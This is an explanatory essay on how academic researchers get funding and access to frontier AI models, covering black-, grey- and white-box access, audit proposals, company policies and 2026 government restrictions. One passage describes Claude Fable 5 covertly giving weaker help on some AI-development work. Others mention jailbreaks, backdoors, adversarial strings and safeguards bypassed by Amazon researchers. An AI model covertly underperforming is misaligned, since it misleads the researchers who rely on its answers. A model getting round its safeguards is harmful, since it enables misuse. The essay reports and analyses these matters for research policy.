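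Another objection is that governments and foundations have agendas too. AI Forge, for example, is a programme about national security, so it offers little to a professor who wants to study how chatbots affect teenagers. Personal connections also matter in a small field. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and one of the fund's 60 grants went to LawZero, a non-profit he founded. AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and does not mention a role for the advisory board.

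A public agency or foundation usually doesn't sell the model that a researcher is testing, though, so it has less to lose if she finds a serious flaw. If one funder dislikes her question, she can also try another, provided that several funders decide separately. The Alignment Project has more than a dozen backers but one selection process, so an applicant it rejects has in effect been turned down by all of them. NSF's cuts remove some of the alternatives.

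Money can buy GPUs for work on open-weight models, or queries to closed ones, but companies don't have to sell anyone their models' parameters. OpenAI says that research requiring frontier models and a lot of compute is often difficult for independent researchers. It suggests that outsiders can contribute through theory and exploratory work, and the Alignment Project funds projects in mathematics, economics and cognitive science that may need little from a company.

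Such work can be valuable, and in these fields a grant may be all an academic needs. But if outsiders kept to theory, only the companies would examine their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues address this separately from their call for funding, by asking regulators to make companies give external auditors access.

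## Access for outside researchers to companies' models

Even with a grant or time on a public supercomputer, an academic needs the company's permission to look inside a closed model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a company can give researchers: access to the model, information about it, and time to study it. They divide access to the model into black-box, grey-box and white-box.

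### What a researcher can learn at each level

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot agrees. The model may lack the right answer, or its training may have made it agree with users even when they are wrong.

With black-box access, a researcher can send the model inputs and read its outputs. She could ask for Australia's capital without suggesting an answer, rephrase the question and repeat it hundreds of times. If the model answers "Canberra" whenever nobody mentions Sydney, it probably has the fact and the user's opinion causes the error. But her conclusion depends on which prompts she tried. Some evaluators at this level also see the model's written reasoning, which may or may not mention the user's opinion.

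Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings. A language model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. If the company shares these probabilities, a single query about Australia's capital might show a researcher 52% for Sydney and 45% for Canberra. With black-box access, she would have to estimate the 52% by repeating the question, and 100 repetitions would still leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Grey-box access might also let her fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples she chooses. She could use examples of an assistant correcting mistaken users, none of them about capitals. If the model then answered "Canberra", the fact was probably already in the model before fine-tuning.

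White-box access lets a researcher inspect and change a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For example, a model might name Canberra as Australia's capital, but answer Sydney when the user suggests it. The researcher could record the activations in both cases, then copy some from the run without the suggestion into the run with it. If the answer changes to Canberra, she has found a part of the model that helps cause the error, which prompting alone could not show.

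None of this explains how the model came to agree with mistaken users. To find out, she might need the training data, to see whether people rating its answers had rewarded agreement, or the company's hidden instructions to the chatbot. Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access often can't replace another. For example, a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, is very hard to find with black-box access, even for someone who has the full training data.

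### Who has asked for access

In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager published *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a report on what access outside researchers need. Structured access means an interface that lets approved researchers do more than ordinary customers while the parameters stay on the company's servers. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that querying a model is an unreliable way to find backdoors and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). They wanted auditors to have white-box access, along with documentation and training data.

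Companies' terms of use can forbid work that safety researchers need to do, such as provoking harmful answers, so researchers risk lawsuits or closed accounts. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of people who test models in good faith. More than 100 researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Independent reviewers would assess researchers' applications, so that companies could not select their own critics. A safe harbour would not show anyone a model's activations, but unlike white-box access on the company's terms, it would limit a company's power to punish research it dislikes.

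Bengio and colleagues proposed the strongest enforcement. They said regulators should require developers to give external auditors on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access from the start of a model's development. The auditors would look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

An auditor works on a question that a regulator or company has set. An academic studying why chatbots agree with mistaken users would get no access under this rule, though she might learn something from the auditors' reports. For academics, Bengio and colleagues ask only that governments spare low-risk research on small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy, but that would not give her access to a company's model.

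### How much access auditors get

Two papers from January 2026 describe the access outside evaluators get in practice, and both propose improvements. Charnock and colleagues examined published reports on tests for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators usually had black-box access, limited information that they often could not verify, and days rather than weeks to do the work. Those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In one case, the non-profit evaluator METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

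They propose three levels of access for evaluators:

1. Black-box access, including to versions without safety training or filters, with basic information and at least 20 business days.
2. Grey-box access, including fine-tuning and probabilities, with a detailed description of how the company ran its own tests.
3. White-box access, with a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and more than 20 business days.

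They call the second level "clearly within reach" because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with any that remain. Companies have also granted many parts of it to somebody before. Yet a week of access to Sonnet 4.5 falls short of even the first level. As of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though they relied on public information and may have missed private arrangements. The evidence for those methods comes from open models, where they have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. The methods would probably work on closed models too, but nobody outside the companies had shown this.

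*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make decisions about safety. Auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. The proposal has four levels of assurance, and current practice reaches the first at best. The top two, one of which would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

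Most outside assessments today use only public information and products. Companies that grant more access usually do so under private contracts, and they can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Brundage and colleagues propose reducing this influence with standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors, and new ways of paying auditors.

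These are good protections for auditors, but they would not make auditing a substitute for academic research. The company's board might receive the full report while the public sees only a summary or redacted version. Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established best practices, so an academic trying out a new method might not qualify.

### What academics can get now

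OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits for its publicly available models, valid for a year. OpenAI's prices may differ, but at the price in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, $40 per million output tokens (pieces of words), $1,000 would buy 25 million tokens. That is enough for 50,000 answers of 500 tokens each, but only 25 runs of an AI agent that writes a million tokens per task.

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company checks whether proposals fit its research priorities. These are broad and include misuse and how models work "mechanistically", though the program's credits buy only ordinary access, which would make mechanistic work difficult. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research papers and does not require approval before publication, which is much better for independence than a company veto. However, OpenAI reserves the right to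 take "appropriate actions" over papers on security or misuse. Safety researchers must still follow its usage rules, and if OpenAI suspends a researcher's account, the researcher has to appeal to OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues wanted an independent party to help prevent such suspensions.

Anthropic also gives free credits for safety research, but not access to unreleased models. It offers more to people who use Claude as a tool for other science, up to $50,000 in credits per project, but requires them to take part in its surveys and interviews. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic can limit or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation.

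A company can also make a model less useful without closing anyone's account. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its 319-page safety document disclosed that the model would covertly give weaker help with some work on developing advanced AI (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the practice "appalling". Within a day or so, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not remove them.

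The covert version was worse for research than an outright refusal, because a scientist can record a refusal but may report a deliberately weakened answer as the best the model can do. Even if the limits affected only a small share of traffic, they could matter in a study of the tasks that set them off.

The law does little for academics who want more access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate companies' models and appoint independent experts to do so. An academic could be one of those experts, but the AI Office would choose whom to appoint and what they investigate. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the Code does not define. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules when testing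 models or publishing the results. This safe harbour is limited because the companies decide which evaluators get access.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to giving academics a right of access. It gives researchers vetted by national regulators access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study certain risks to society, but it does not create a general right to examine AI models. In the United States, California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and say how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to give any evaluators access.

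### The restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic described its new model in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) but did not release it to the public. The model had found serious security flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic feared that attackers would use models like it against banks, hospitals and power systems. Anthropic therefore limited access to selected organisations that could use the model to fix such flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that access would expand to about 200 organisations, adding some in industries such as power, healthcare and communications.

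Restricting the model's release was a reasonable way to give defenders a head start, but it also meant that most academics could not check what Anthropic said about its most capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that a public version, Fable 5, came out less than three months after the restricted one. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a new restricted version, but much stronger safeguards.

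Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

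The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but more than 40 people, many of them prominent in cybersecurity, made a similar argument in a letter that Axios covered in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*.

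On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic also added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. A researcher who had started an experiment in early June therefore lost the model for almost three weeks and got back a slightly different system. Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to important new models, and computing power for their research.

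The government can thus withdraw access even when the company wants to provide it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, American students in a university lab could have kept the model under the order while their foreign colleagues lost it. OpenAI was also affected. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

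Later Mythos models remained restricted. Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations, and the UK's AI Security Institute did not get to test it before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Mythos 5.2 is available to vetted organisations through verification programmes. Since even a government institute with an established relationship with the company can miss out, a professor without one has little assurance of access.

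### Companies' reasons for limiting access

Misuse is the most serious reason to limit access. Evaluators often need a version of the model without safeguards, which someone could use to plan a cyberattack. Theft is another reason. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used a model's output probabilities to work out details of its design, and access to gradients, which show how small changes inside a model would affect its output, could reveal more. Access to training data or users' conversations could expose personal information. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

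Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. A researcher could work through an interface that never releases the parameters, or on the company's premises. The company could give her a temporary account, let her see only what she needs and record what she does. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments) could let her analyse data without copying it, though current versions need everyone involved to be online at once. A dedicated contact at the company could reduce the burden on other staff.

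These measures make access safer for the company, but some also make the researcher less independent. A non-disclosure agreement can protect trade secrets, but it can also stop her from publishing an embarrassing result. A company that records everything she does with its model will know what she is studying, and perhaps what she has found, before she publishes. A facility run by a university or public body could keep her work hidden from the company, but the company would have to trust the facility with its model. Vetting has a similar problem. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied the access they need.

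Supporting academics is harder for companies than supporting auditors. A company can assign staff to help three auditors before a release and gets a safety assessment in return. Hundreds of academics with their own questions would need far more help, and some would produce nothing the company wanted.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

An academic who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access without asking anyone. She can run every experiment on the Sydney question that needs only the model and publish the results, and others can repeat the experiments on an identical copy years later. She usually doesn't get the training data, although a few smaller models, such as Pythia, include it.

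Large open models also need a lot of hardware, which public compute can provide. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Loading it requires at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, more than three times as many as a typical academic can use at once.

Results from open models don't always apply to closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to create strings of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. The strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. One possible reason is that Vicuna, an open model they used, was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled OpenAI's models more closely than Claude 2.

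Open-weight models are a better substitute for some questions than for others. Anthropic said that other models, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report, so an academic could have studied that behaviour without Fable. But experiments on a weaker model can't show how an ability works if the model lacks it. RUSI says that open models have narrowed the gap in cybersecurity but that closed models still have an advantage in the most difficult reasoning about how to exploit flaws.

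A closed product also includes things that an open model can't reproduce, such as the company's filters and hidden instructions. For example, when Fable 5's cybersecurity filter blocks a request, a different model answers it. An academic who found the cause of the Sydney error in an open model could predict when a closed chatbot would make the same mistake, and test the prediction by prompting the chatbot. A correct prediction would be evidence that the two models' errors have the same cause, but she would need the company's permission to look for that cause inside the closed model.
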